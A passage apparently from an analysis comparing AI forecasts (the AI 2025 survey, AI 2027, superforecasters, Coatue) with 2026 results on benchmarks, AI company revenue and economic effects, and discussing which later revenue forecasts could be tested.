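- The respondents to the AI 2025 survey were too low on revenue, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88% and the best score was 81%.
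- *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, but had most other things happening too soon.
- Todd was far too low on FrontierMath and is probably too high on revenue.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and they were right. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the economy while badly underestimating both AI's capabilities and AI companies' revenue.

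People with very different views about AGI expected similar revenue in 2026. *AI 2027* had the leading company's revenue growing from $18 billion in late 2025 to $38 billion in September 2026, a pace that would have taken it to a little under $50 billion by the end of the year. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for two companies, or an average of $45 billion each. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about a year, while the superforecasters have consistently expected slower progress. Actual revenue in 2026 was well above both forecasts, so we can't use it to judge which of them is right about AGI.

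The forecasts for 2029 and later should be more useful because they differ much more. Coatue expected Anthropic to earn $200 billion in 2031. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue keeps tripling, it will pass $2 trillion in the first half of 2029. A result near either figure would be strong evidence against the other forecast, but even $2 trillion in revenue would not show how much of the work AI could do on its own.
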